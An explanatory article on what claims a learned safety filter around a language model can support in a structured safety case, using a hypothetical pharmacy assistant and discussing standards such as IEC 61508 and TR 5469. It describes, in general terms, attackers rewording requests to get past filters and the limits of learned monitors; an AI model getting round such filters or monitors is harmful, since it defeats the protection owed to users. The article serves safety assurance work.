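# What claims a learned safety filter can support inside a structured safety case

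## What a learned safety filter does and what a safety case asks of it

A learned safety filter, or guardrail, is a trained classifier that runs alongside a large language model. It scores each user request or model reply, and blocks or flags the text when the score passes a threshold. Companies that build products on language models use these filters to stop the products from, for example, helping someone plan a poisoning. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and offshore platforms have written safety cases for decades, while AI developers have only recently begun to write them.

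Companies rely heavily on filters when they claim that their assistants are safe to use. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a benchmark of 33 filtering systems from 17 developers, calls filters "the operational base of every safety claim a deployer can make". OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) describes safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. How much a filter can contribute to a safety case depends on how the filter works and what the case requires of it.

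### The path of a request

Suppose a customer types a question into a company's chat assistant. An input filter scores the text before the language model receives it. If the score is below the threshold, the model writes a reply. An output filter then scores the reply, usually together with the request, and the customer sees the reply only if this score is low enough too. The operator decides whether a high score from either filter leads to blocking or flagging. If the system blocks the exchange, the customer gets a fixed message instead of an answer. If the system flags it, it records the exchange for a human reviewer and may hold the answer back in the meantime.

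Some products run only an input filter or only an output filter. An input filter sees only the request, so it has to predict what the model would say. An output filter checks the actual reply, so it is better suited to catching cases where the model should have refused and did not. *Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs* (Bueno Momcilovic, Balta and colleagues, 2024) places both filters in a system with five layers: the user interface with its access controls, the input check, the model itself, the output check, and whatever people or software do with the answer afterwards.

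### From text to a score, and from a score to a decision

The classifier is a neural network. It splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and runs those numbers through many layers of arithmetic. Training sets the coefficients of that arithmetic using examples that people or other models have labelled safe or unsafe. The network outputs a single number, *s*, which by convention lies between 0 and 1 and is higher for text that resembles the unsafe examples.

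Most current filters are language models used for a narrower task. *Opir* (2026) describes the method as "prompt-conditioned classification", in which the filter receives an instruction, a list of forbidden categories and the text to classify, then generates a verdict such as the word "unsafe". An operator who wants a score can use the probability the model assigns to that word relative to the alternatives. Smaller classifiers, which *Opir* calls encoder-based, produce the score directly without generating text. They cost less to run but lose some coverage and accuracy.

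A score of 0.9 need not mean a 90% chance that the request is hazardous. Unless someone has checked the scores against real frequencies, they only rank texts from less to more suspicious, and the operator turns the ranking into decisions by picking a threshold *t*. The filter blocks when *s* ≥ *t*. Two error rates follow:

- miss rate = P(*s* < *t*, given that the request is hazardous)
- false alarm rate = P(*s* ≥ *t*, given that the request is permitted)

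Papers often report the detection rate, or recall, which is one minus the miss rate. Lowering the threshold *t* blocks more borderline texts, so misses fall and false alarms rise. Raising *t* does the reverse. To reduce both at once, the developer needs a classifier whose scores better separate harmful and harmless requests.

Qwen3Guard, a filter from Alibaba, gives operators a coarse version of this choice. It has a "controversial" label between safe and unsafe, which operators count as harmful in strict mode. In that mode, the largest version had the highest detection rate on the input test that Waibl and colleagues ran, catching 94.9% of harmful requests and flagging no benign ones. But their test excluded borderline content, where a strict setting would cause the most false alarms.

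Both error rates depend on the filter's threshold and the population of requests it is tested on, so neither rate can be interpreted without that information. Lakera Guard, a commercial product, ran at its default setting on two groups of test sets in the same benchmark and caught about 95% of the attacks in each. Its false alarm rate was 14.4% on one group and 81.9% on the other, where the benign requests used wording typical of attacks.

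### Refusal training and hand-written rules

Filters are easy to confuse with two other safeguards. One is refusal training, in which the developer adjusts the language model itself so that it declines hazardous requests. The same network that could produce the harmful answer then also has to withhold it, and the operator has no separate score to inspect or threshold to adjust. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (2026) similarly places training methods at the model level, and monitoring and access control at the deployment level. The difference matters to a company that rents its language model, because it can replace or retune a filter but usually cannot retrain the model.

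The older alternative to a learned filter is a hand-written rule, such as a list of banned phrases, which an engineer can read to see what it blocks. Nobody can read a learned filter that way, because its behaviour depends on millions or billions of coefficients set in training, but it can catch rewordings that no rule-writer thought of.

### The main families in 2026

Many of the best-known filters have downloadable weights and were built by fine-tuning a general-purpose model from the same developer. The figures below come mostly from *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark that compares such filters. *AprielGuard* (2025) provides the larger size of gpt-oss-safeguard.

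| Family | Developer | Built on | Parameters | Training samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | Meta | Llama 4 | 12 billion | not given |
| ShieldGemma | Google | Gemma 2 | 2 or 9 billion | 10,500 |
| Qwen3Guard | Alibaba | Qwen 3 | 0.6, 4 or 8 billion | 1.19 million |
| Nemotron Guard | Nvidia | Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 514,617 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI | gpt-oss | 20 or 120 billion | not given |

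IBM's Granite Guardian is a similar filter, and one of its versions can reason before it gives a verdict. *TRACE* lists Nemotron Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard as accepting user-defined risk categories, which matters to any business whose hazards are not on a standard list. *UniGuard* (2026) distinguishes two more specialised kinds: filters such as AgentDoG that examine the whole record of an AI agent's actions, and filters such as DynaGuard that check text against a written policy. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers normally run only around Anthropic's own models, so other companies cannot install them separately.

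An operator can also skip the dedicated filter and ask a general-purpose model whether a text is harmful. Waibl and colleagues found that the best dedicated filters and the best general-purpose models both caught 93–96% of plain harmful content, with no significant difference between them, but the dedicated filters were about five times faster. The general-purpose models did better on requests written in the style of an attack, with a median false alarm rate of 14.2%, against 50.4% for the dedicated filters.

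### Where safety cases come from

In 1957 a reactor at Windscale in the north of England caught fire. According to NEI Magazine's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*, the accident led to Britain's first Nuclear Installations Act and to a nuclear inspectorate. The *Nuclear Installations Act 1965* consolidated the early legislation, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of the safety case to that year. Sites licensed under the 1965 Act must still produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, according to *Safety cases*, a guide that the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) issued to its inspectors in June 2026.

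Other industries followed after disasters of their own, such as the 1988 loss of the Piper Alpha oil platform. Kelly (2011), in *Introduction to Safety Cases*, notes that these industries already had safety standards, often prescriptive codes. A designer who met the regulator's list of requirements could declare the system safe without anyone having to think systematically about whether it was. A safety case makes the designer or operator responsible for arguing that the system meets a safety objective and for showing that argument to someone able to criticise it.

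The usual definition of a safety case comes from a British Ministry of Defence standard, Def Stan 00-56, which describes it as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence". The argument must make a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that the system is safe for one application in one operating environment. A safety case for a filter in a homework helper therefore does not transfer to the same filter in a pharmacy.

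*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) starts from the assumption that a system is unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise. That argument has to concern outcomes, so the objective of a safety case should be a claim like "The risk is below this level" rather than a description of process like "We tested with the best available techniques." The paper also reports little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do. The method is labor-intensive too. *A Methodology for Safety Case Development* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1998) reports that assessing the software of one Canadian reactor protection system took around 50 person-years, probably more than writing it had.

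### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

A claim is what the author asserts. Evidence is the test results, analyses and records that support the claim. The argument is the reasoning, including any assumptions, that connects the evidence to the claim. Claims usually form a tree. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes developers starting from a broad claim and dividing it repeatedly until the sub-claims are small enough to test.

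Engineers draw these trees in two main notations. Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) uses the three terms directly. In the early version by Bishop and Bloomfield, a claim proved in one part of the case can serve as evidence in another, and two independent arguments can support the same claim so that it still holds if one of them is flawed. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which the Safety-Critical Systems Club maintains in its *GSN Community Standard* (2021), calls a claim a goal, an item of evidence a solution, and the reasoning that splits a goal into smaller ones a strategy. It also has symbols for context, assumptions and justifications. ONR tells its inspectors not to insist on either notation, so long as logical argument connects the evidence to the claim.

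A defeater is a specific reason why a claim could be false, or why its evidence could fail to support it. Version 3 of GSN added defeaters to the diagram as "counter goals", which challenge elements of the case. If a challenge succeeds, the author marks the element as defeated, and can then answer the challenge, narrow the claim or find better evidence. *Dialectic Extension*, a page from a GSN tool's manual, illustrates the notation. Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues use counter goals in their sample cases for language-model systems. They expect some attacks to succeed, and judge a case by how well it accommodates those that do.

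### Why a benchmark score is not yet an argument

A small fragment of a case for a filter could have three boxes.

- **Claim:** The filter blocks at least 90% of the hazardous requests that this assistant receives.
- **Argument:** The test requests resemble the hazardous requests that customers send, competent people labelled them, and the assistant runs the tested version of the filter at the tested threshold. The rate in the test is therefore a fair estimate of the rate in use.
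- **Evidence:** A test report, in which the filter blocked 94.9% of 1,100 harmful requests.

The benchmark supplies only the third box. Every statement in the second box concerns how the test relates to the deployment, and the test report cannot establish any of them. A reviewer might object that the test covered eleven general categories of harm while the assistant's customers ask about medicines. That objection is a defeater because it removes the reason for thinking that the 94.9% figure applies to the deployment, without disputing the figure itself.

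Waibl and colleagues encountered a defeater while building their benchmark. In the first run, a small model from the French company Mistral scored about 97%, far ahead of every other system. The team had generated some of the test requests with another Mistral model, and suspected that the winner was detecting statistical patterns that model had left in the text. They had a different model paraphrase the generated requests, and the score dropped to 94% while no other system's score changed materially. Both scores were accurate, but the first partly measured something other than the ability to recognise harm.

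Kelly writes that "Evidence without Argument is unexplained", but people who write safety cases for AI sometimes leave out the argument. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published case in which the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests on evidence with no argument connecting the two.

### An example: the pharmacy assistant

A hypothetical pharmacy chain has an assistant that answers questions about medicines, repeat prescriptions and opening hours. The assistant receives 1,000,000 requests a day. Of these, 100 are hazardous, meaning that the filter's policy requires it to block them. One example is a request for a dose that would kill a relative without anyone noticing. The other 999,900 are permitted, including some that look alarming but are innocent, such as a parent asking how much paracetamol is dangerous for a toddler.

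A learned filter scores every request before the language model receives it. The filter misses 1% of hazardous requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of permitted ones. The language model has also been trained to refuse hazardous requests, and without the filter it would answer 10% of them.

These figures are, by assumption, the true rates in daily use. The chain's engineers would not know them and would have to base their argument on test reports, logs and the vendor's documentation.

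## How safety standards treat machine-learned components

The pharmacy chain's engineers might hope to learn from a safety standard how good the filter has to be. In most industries the first one to check is IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for functional safety, which is the part of safety that depends on protective systems working correctly. The standard defines a safety function as one that brings equipment to a safe state or keeps it there. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) gives the emergency stop as an example. A filter that stops a dangerous answer from reaching a customer seems to fit that definition, but the way IEC 61508 assigns numbers to safety functions does not work for a trained classifier.

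### Random failures, systematic failures and integrity levels

When a relay fails because its contacts have worn out, engineers call it a random hardware failure. Nobody can predict when a particular relay will fail, but a manufacturer can count failures across thousands of relays and estimate a rate. A systematic failure comes from a mistake in the design, the specification or the operating procedures, and it recurs whenever the same conditions recur. Software does not wear out, so its failures are systematic, and a fresh copy of a faulty program has the same fault.

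IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels (SILs) and gives each a band of tolerable failure. One set of bands applies to functions that are needed no more than once a year ("low demand"), and another to those that are needed more often or work continuously.

| Level | Low demand: chance of dangerous failure per demand | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
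| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Each band includes its lower limit and excludes its upper limit. The lowest limits, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, reflect what relatively complex systems can currently achieve, according to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the draft third edition of the standard's first part.

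An engineer can calculate from the failure rates of its parts whether a hardware design falls within a band, but no such calculation exists for software. The IEC draft states that "the probability of occurrence of systematic failures cannot in general be quantified", and allows a developer to treat the target as achieved after meeting all of the standard's requirements. A SIL 2 claim for a program therefore describes how people specified, wrote, reviewed and tested it. Higher levels require stricter methods. The software part of the current edition, IEC (2010), sets requirements for each phase of this work. Nearly 80 of the 98 pages in the 61508 Association's *CASS Guide* (2023), which assessors use to check software against the standard, cover these requirements.

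Operating history offers a partial exception. An annex to Part 7, which IEC has revised for the third edition, covers software that is "proven in use". Under this approach, a long service record can support a claim if the new use resembles the old one and the operator would have noticed any failures. Either condition would be hard for a learned filter to meet, because developers replace filters often and a request that the filter misses triggers no alarm.

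### Reading a 1% miss rate as an integrity level

The pharmacy filter misses 1% of hazardous requests. That rate, 10⁻², is at the edge of the low-demand band for SIL 1, so a slight improvement would appear to move the filter into SIL 2. A vendor could present this comparison using only accurate figures.

The low-demand column does not apply because the assistant receives 100 hazardous requests a day, not one a year. The filter is therefore a high-demand function, measured in dangerous failures per hour. If it misses 1% of these requests, it fails once a day, or about 0.04 times an hour, which is some 4,000 times the upper limit for SIL 1. To reach SIL 1 at this volume, the filter could miss no more than about one hazardous request in 417,000, or one every eleven years.

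The 1% also differs in kind from a relay's failure rate, because it describes a mix of requests, some of which the filter always catches and some of which it always misses. If one customer found a wording that gets through and 100 other people a day copied it, the chain would have 101 misses in 200 hazardous requests, a miss rate just over 50%, with no change to the filter.

Even a far better measurement would not qualify a trained classifier for a safety integrity level (SIL), because software qualifies through its development process. The developer of a trained classifier cannot show the requirement-by-requirement specification and review that this process relies on. Specialists in software reliability would point out that a program has a probability of failure once the distribution of demands on it is fixed, and that statistical tests can estimate this probability. Such an estimate can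 be good evidence for a claim about a filter, but it does not establish a SIL.

### Usage levels and technology classes

ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024 is the most direct attempt to fit AI into this framework. It is a technical report, so it gives guidance but sets no requirements. The Bureau of Indian Standards has adopted the text unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). TR 5469 notes that mature functional safety standards do not cover AI and that some forbid it. It then classifies each use of AI along two axes.

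The first axis, the usage level, describes where the AI sits in relation to the safety function. The pharmacy examples below are invented.

| Level | Role of the AI | Pharmacy example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, able to make decisions automatically | The filter blocks requests, and the safety case relies on it |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, unable to decide automatically | The filter flags exchanges, and a pharmacist decides |
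| B1 | A development tool only, for a function that can decide automatically | A model drafts blocking rules that later run by themselves |
| B2 | A development tool only, for a function that cannot decide automatically | A model drafts rules that only alert staff |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | The filter is an extra on which the case does not rely |
| D | Outside the safety function, and separated so that it cannot affect it | A separate model answers questions about opening hours |

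TR 5469 assigns Level C to any AI technique that clearly adds risk reduction and "whose failure is not critical to the level of acceptable risk". Companies often describe their filters this way, as one more layer. Calculating the risk without the filter tests that description. Without its filter, the pharmacy's language model would answer 10% of the 100 hazardous requests it receives each day, giving ten harmful answers. If the chain cannot accept ten, the filter's failure is critical and the filter belongs at Level A1. The vendor cannot settle the level in advance, because the same product could be at A1 in the pharmacy and at C in a shoe shop.

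Having the filter flag instead of block would move it to A2, but that is not clearly an improvement. TR 5469 warns that a human overseer sometimes fails to reduce risk and can add new risks, and the pharmacy's reviewer would face about 5,000 false alarms a day.

Refusal training is harder to classify under TR 5469 than a filter is. The report's order of priority for reducing risk is to make the design inherently safe, then add guards and protective devices, then inform the user. A filter is a guard, while training the language model to refuse is closer to safe design, and the report offers no method for AI used in that step. However, one of its examples for Level C is a technique that raises or lowers the number of demands on a safety system, and refusal training does this to an output filter.

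The second axis is the technology class. In Class I, developers can build and review the technology using existing functional safety standards. In Class II, those standards are not enough, but developers can identify further requirements and methods that would achieve the necessary risk reduction. In Class III, nobody knows of such methods. A single product can span several classes. In TR 5469's example, a neural network's C++ libraries are Class I, while the deep learning model itself is more likely Class II or III. In the pharmacy filter, the classifier that produces the score is a learned model, while the code that compares the score with the threshold and sends the fixed refusal message is ordinary software.

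Whether the classifier is Class II or Class III matters because, for Class III, the report's example table records no known set of properties and methods at any level from A1 to C. Relabelling a Class III filter as an extra layer would therefore not help. A Class II argument seems possible for a narrow hazard, such as plainly worded requests for a lethal dose, because a team can define the hazard, collect examples and test on them. It seems much harder to make for requests from people who deliberately disguise what they want. The table also restricts Levels A1 to C to models that learn offline, which would exclude a filter that retrains itself on the day's traffic.

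André Steimers and Thomas Bömer, of the German statutory accident insurers' institute for occupational safety, objected to these classes while the report was still a draft. In KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, they argued that the classes depend only on compliance with existing or future safety standards, and that the features of the technology "play no role whatsoever". Yet the report was written because those standards did not cover AI. They also complained that the usage levels ignore the actual risk posed by the whole system, and suggested that the draft's section on the properties of AI systems would be a better basis for sorting technologies.

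The published text partly addresses the objection. It describes those properties, including explainability, the complexity of the environment and security, as highly relevant to the classification, and a technology's class now depends partly on whether methods exist to satisfy a chosen set of properties. But the main objection still holds, because a filter could move from Class III to Class II when somebody publishes a new test method, even if the filter itself hasn't changed. A defender of the scheme could answer that the class is meant to record what people can currently demonstrate. That is useful to know for a safety case, but the class doesn't measure how dangerous the component is.

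### From data to acceptance criteria

Where existing standards fall short, TR 5469 proposes a three-stage realization principle. The stages are acquiring data, inducing knowledge (including through training) from data and human expertise, and processing inputs to generate outputs. For each stage, the developer chooses desirable properties, breaks them into topics, picks methods to address each topic, and derives acceptance criteria from the methods. An overall argument, for instance an assurance case, must then connect these criteria to an accepted principle of tolerable risk, such as reducing risk "as low as reasonably practicable".

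For the pharmacy's data, a desirable property would be coverage of the hazards, and one topic under it would be whether the examples include overdoses disguised as veterinary questions. The method might be to have pharmacists write and label such examples, and the criterion might be at least 500 for each listed hazard. For the training stage, the property could be stability under rewording, with a criterion that the filter gives the same verdict on 19 of every 20 paraphrases. For the output stage, the team would check that the assistant runs the tested version at the tested threshold. These figures are invented, and the report supplies none of its own. It shows the developer how to get from a property to a numerical criterion, which the developer then has to defend.

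### What makes a trained model hard to verify

In ordinary safety software, verification means checking the program against a specification written in advance. A filter has a policy, such as "block requests for help with poisoning", but the training examples, not the policy, define its behaviour. TR 5469 observes that this breaks traceability, because there is no individual statement to check an individual behaviour against.

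An engineer also cannot repair a learned component one behaviour at a time. In conventional software, a team usually maps each identified risk to one or more countermeasures, designs them not to interfere with each other, and verifies each separately. If the pharmacy's engineers find that the filter misses questions about insulin and add 1,000 insulin examples to its training, the new coefficients also change how it scores questions about paracetamol, so the earlier test results no longer apply. A tester of ordinary software can check that every branch has run, but a neural network runs much the same arithmetic on every input, so the structure of its code gives little help in choosing tests. TR 5469 adds that model outputs can look unpredictable even when the algorithm is deterministic, and that inputs drift away from the training data over time.

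TR 5469's main remedy is to tie the data to the hazard analysis. The test data should include examples of every hazardous scenario, cover the reasonable variations of each, be large and diverse enough, and produce stable results when an input changes in ways a human would consider irrelevant. This is considerably stricter than requiring a good score on a general benchmark, which may not include any questions about medicines. TR 5469 also warns that comparing two models trained on the same data is likely to miss gaps in coverage, because both models would lack the same scenarios.

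The report acknowledges that testing cannot establish a hard upper bound on the error rate. For a given distribution of inputs, testing can produce a confidence interval on the maximum error, assuming the test data are sufficiently similar to what the system receives in production. That assumption is easier to defend for a camera in a factory than for a text box open to the public.

Safety standards fit guardrails least well when it comes to deliberate attack. A large part of a guardrail's work is dealing with people who want it to fail, whereas most safety functions deal with equipment faults. TR 5469 separates inputs that corrupt the running software, for which ordinary IT security standards exist, from inputs that lead a model to a wrong output while the software runs normally. It considers existing standards insufficient for the second kind and discusses countermeasures such as training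 on adversarial examples, citing cases where defences failed. But it does not address how to control malevolent action arising from a cybersecurity threat. The draft third edition of IEC 61508 requires developers to consider such action during hazard analysis but does not say how to prevent it.

A filter team would do harm by copying the report's suggestion that protection against attack may sometimes be unnecessary when the only possible victims are the attackers themselves. The suggestion is reasonable for someone who tampers with their own equipment. But a pharmacy customer who gets round the filter to ask about a lethal dose for themselves is both attacker and victim, and is also one of the people who most need the filter's protection.

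### When the supervisor is the learned part

TR 5469 holds that designing an architecture that can tolerate a failure without losing its safety properties is better than only improving the AI's quality. It describes three patterns. In the first, a detector monitors the AI component and switches to a safe back-up when it finds a problem. The back-up can be as simple as cutting the power. In the second, a supervisor limits the AI's outputs to a range already known to be safe. Engineers sometimes call this arrangement a safety cage. The third runs several AI components in parallel and compares or combines their outputs.

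A safety cage is usually attractive because the supervising component is simple. If an engineer can show that a conventional limiter never lets a robot arm exceed a certain speed, the behavior of the neural network behind it hardly matters, however strange. An LLM guardrail seems to reverse this, because the safety function is itself a learned component that supervises another learned component.

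That reading of the report is too strong, because the report's scope expressly includes AI inside a safety function. Its first pattern allows the monitor to be an AI component, provided the developer considers how independent it is from the system it monitors. The report also suggests using machine learning to monitor outputs that cannot be modelled conventionally, which fairly describes free text. Its classification covers this arrangement at Level A1.

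A guardrail is a fairly standard example of the first pattern, with a learned detector and a conventional back-up. The fixed refusal message is the equivalent of cutting the power, and an engineer can verify it completely. The learned detector does change the argument, though. A safety case can rest on a conventional monitor because people understand it, whereas a learned monitor has every difficulty described above for the assistant's model, and the case needs evidence that the two do not fail on the same inputs. TR 5469 recommends diversity for this purpose, for example different teams, labelling rules and training data. Many filters are fine-tuned versions of a general-purpose model, so engineers should not assume this diversity exists.

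The pharmacy could still follow part of the favoured pattern by adding a hand-written rule that withholds any reply containing a dose above the maximum in the medicine's approved leaflet. Pharmacists could check that rule line by line, but it would not catch a reply that describes how to hide the taste of a drug. The report also notes that simple limits can restrict an AI component so heavily that its behaviour mimics the limiter. A dose rule strict enough to cover every hazard would leave customers with little information beyond the leaflet. A conventional rule can therefore cover some of the hazards, but the safety case still depends on the filter for the rest.

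### Road vehicles and aircraft

The car industry has gone further than the general report TR 5469. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) extends the existing vehicle safety standards to AI components, including AI that serves as a safety mechanism. ISO concedes in the introduction that applications vary too much, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk. The document instead helps each project build its own assurance argument, as does AMLAS, the University of York's method for machine-learned components. ISO/PAS 8800 leaves out TR 5469's classes and usage levels, although many of the underlying concepts carry over.

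UL 4600, which the American standards organisation UL first published in 2020 for driverless vehicles and other autonomous products, makes the safety case the central requirement. It lists many topics that the case must address or justify leaving out, and it sets no pass mark for performance. It also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements taken during operation that show whether the case's claims still hold.

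Aviation software developers traditionally trace every line of code back to a requirement. Machine learning disrupts this practice because, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer note in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, it infers functions from data instead of having engineers code them from requirements. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) responded with "learning assurance", which it first set out in a joint study with a Swiss start-up, according to Aviation Week's *EASA Teams On First Guidelines For Machine Learning In Aircraft*. EASA has since developed the idea in its own guidance.

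| | ISO/PAS 8800 | UL 4600 | EASA's learning assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | A life cycle for datasets, with their own safety analysis, verification and maintenance | An argument that the training and test data suit the intended use | Data that completely represent the defined operating conditions, with separate training and test sets |
| Requirements | Derived from the safety requirements on the vehicle system | The developer's own, linked to the hazards it identifies | Passed down from the aircraft system to the learned component |
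| Testing | Component and integration tests, then safety validation | Any methods that the developer can justify | Verification of the trained model, and again of the version installed on the aircraft |
| Argument | A project-specific assurance argument, with periodic re-evaluation in operation | A full safety case, with independent assessment | Evidence against a list of objectives |

A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, the American and European standards bodies, has worked on machine learning since 2019 and is preparing an industry standard for aviation. The slides for SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publishing its guidelines on developing and assuring aircraft systems that contain machine learning. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on the draft in August 2025, and EUROCAE's *WG-114*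 lists a companion volume of supporting information as a draft due in June 2027. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a project that ran from 2021 to 2024, describes uncertainty about how to certify these systems.

Of the three approaches, UL 4600's seems the easiest to apply to a filter, since it depends least on a particular technology or a fixed set of conditions. EASA's would be the hardest. An aircraft maker can define the altitudes, light levels and runway types in which a vision system will operate and check whether the data cover them. The pharmacy chain can define which medicines it sells, but it cannot define in advance what people will type. ISO/PAS 8800's most useful contribution is probably its treatment of datasets as safety-related items with their own hazards, because mislabelled poisoning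 questions can cause errors in both the filter and the test that should have caught them.

### The next edition of IEC 61508 and TS 22440

The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. IEC (2026) records that voting on Part 1 of the third edition closed on 13 November 2026, with the document still in development, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date. Steimers and Bömer had written that the revision made no provision for AI, but the 2025 IEC draft did cover it, using TR 5469's scheme. The draft applies to Class I software without further conditions, to Class II software only in combination with extra requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440, and to Class III only for the hardware that runs the software. The final wording may differ.

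Much therefore depends on TS 22440, a technical specification that a joint group of AI and functional safety experts is writing in three parts. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* describes Part 1 as requirements for use alongside the applicable functional safety standards. BSI's *Artificial intelligence* covers Part 2, which gives guidance, including general considerations on how security threats can affect safety. Part 3 contains examples. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* lists its latest stage as the close of comments on a committee draft, on 11 April 2026, so it still has to pass another vote before publication. The new IEC 61508 could therefore refer a company with a Class II filter to a document that is not yet available.

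Many filters may fall outside the scope of IEC 61508, which does not cover a single system that can meet the tolerable risk alone with less than SIL 1 integrity. The members of the TS 22440 group seem aware of this gap. A post to a system safety mailing list, *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, acknowledges the view that risk reduction below SIL 1 should not be regulated too strongly. It proposes requiring requirements management, configuration management and solid proof that the concept is valid at that level, and describes this as the direction of the group's work. The post is one person's informal account, but these three requirements would suit a filter better than a SIL would.

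### What European law requires of safeguards

Unlike most standards, the EU's AI Act is legally binding. Its obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models took effect on 2 August 2025, and ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) notes that providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models already on the market into compliance. For most of these models, the duties concern documentation, transparency and copyright. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, must also evaluate their models (including by adversarial testing), assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

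The code of practice for general-purpose models, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives providers a voluntary way to show that they meet these duties. Its safety and security chapter lists several example mitigations, including monitoring and filtering a model's inputs and outputs and training the model to refuse. It calls for mitigations that withstand adversarial pressure. Signatories must also explain why they consider the remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that justification. This is close to requiring a safety case that states its defeaters. The code doesn't set a maximum miss rate for filters or specify how to measure the miss rate.

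These duties fall on the company that provides the language model, and they concern large-scale dangers such as biological weapons. They would not specify how well the pharmacy chain's filter must recognise a question about poisoning a relative. Other parts of the Act could apply to the chain. As adopted in 2024, the Act defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function for a product or AI system, or whose failure endangers health and safety. The pharmacy's filter appears to fit this definition. The stricter rules for high-risk systems apply only under further conditions, such as the product being a medical device that needs outside assessment. Whether an assistant that answers general questions about medicines qualifies depends on what the chain says it is for.

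No functional safety standard discussed here appears to cover an LLM guardrail by name. TR 5469 draws its examples from cameras, robots and vehicles, and ISO/PAS 8800 and the aviation guidance apply only to their own industries. The code of practice comes closest, since it mentions filtering inputs and outputs. A company that wants to rely on a filter can take vocabulary, a list of known difficulties and some demanding expectations about data from these documents, but it will have to write the claim and the argument itself.

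## How a claim about a filter is stated and argued

The pharmacy chain's first attempt at a claim might read: "Our filter blocks 99% of harmful requests." Two careful engineers could test that sentence in different ways, get 99% and 70%, and both be right. Before anyone can test it properly, the chain has to settle six things:

- the hazard, since a filter can be good at recognising poisoning and poor at recognising forged prescriptions
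- the policy text, with its date, because a new paragraph about veterinary drugs changes which requests count as hazardous even if the filter stays the same
- the population of inputs, for example typed requests in English, or requests in any language
- the attacker, who might be a customer typing plainly, someone who rewords a refused request a few times, or someone running a program that tries thousands of wordings
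- the period, since customers' requests in December may differ from those in March
- the exact version of the filter and its threshold, including any update that the vendor installs automatically

With invented values, the claim becomes: "From 1 January to 30 June, version 4.2 of the filter, at a threshold of 0.80, will miss no more than 1.4% of English-language requests for help with poisoning another person, as defined in section 3 of the 1 December policy, from customers who do not disguise what they want." This is clumsy, but a reviewer can check every part of it. It leaves out people who disguise what they want, and a miss rate is probably the wrong kind of claim for them.

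### Six kinds of claim

The capital letters in these templates stand for values that the author of the safety case fills in.

| Kind of claim | Template | Main defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Score on a test set | "Version V at threshold T blocked D% of the N requests labelled hazardous in test set S." | The labels are wrong. |
| Bounded miss rate | "With C% confidence, version V at threshold T misses at most M% of hazardous requests in population P during period Q." | The tested requests do not represent P, or P has changed. |
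| Cost to defeat | "An attacker with skill K and access A needs at least H hours to get a harmful answer about hazard Z." | Somebody finds a cheaper way, or publishes one that others can copy. |
| Proof over a region | "Version V blocks every input in region R." | The hazardous requests that people send lie outside R. |
| Integrity | "Every request passes through the filter, and the system blocks the request if the filter crashes." | Some route to the model bypasses the filter. |
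| Detect and respond | "If the filter misses a request of type Z, the operator finds out within D hours and stops a repeat within E hours." | The miss leaves no trace that anyone would notice. |

The easiest claim to support is the filter's score on a test set, but that claim covers only the requests in the set. To claim that the filter misses at most a certain share of hazardous requests, the operator needs to test it on hazardous requests that represent those its customers send, and on enough of them to support the stated confidence level.

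The effort needed to defeat a filter is measured in hours rather than as a percentage because attackers choose their own requests, so there is no fixed population to take a percentage of. The 2025 example safety case for misuse safeguards relies on an estimate of this kind. A filter's miss rate does not determine how long it takes to defeat. A determined person might defeat a filter in an hour even if it misses only 1% of plainly worded requests. Another filter might withstand a week of skilled attack but miss a tenth of the plain requests that customers write in Polish.

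Unlike testing, a proof covers every input in its region, including those nobody has tried. Its value depends on which inputs the region contains. A proof about every misspelling of 200 listed sentences would be an achievement, but it would cover very few of the ways someone could ask about poison.

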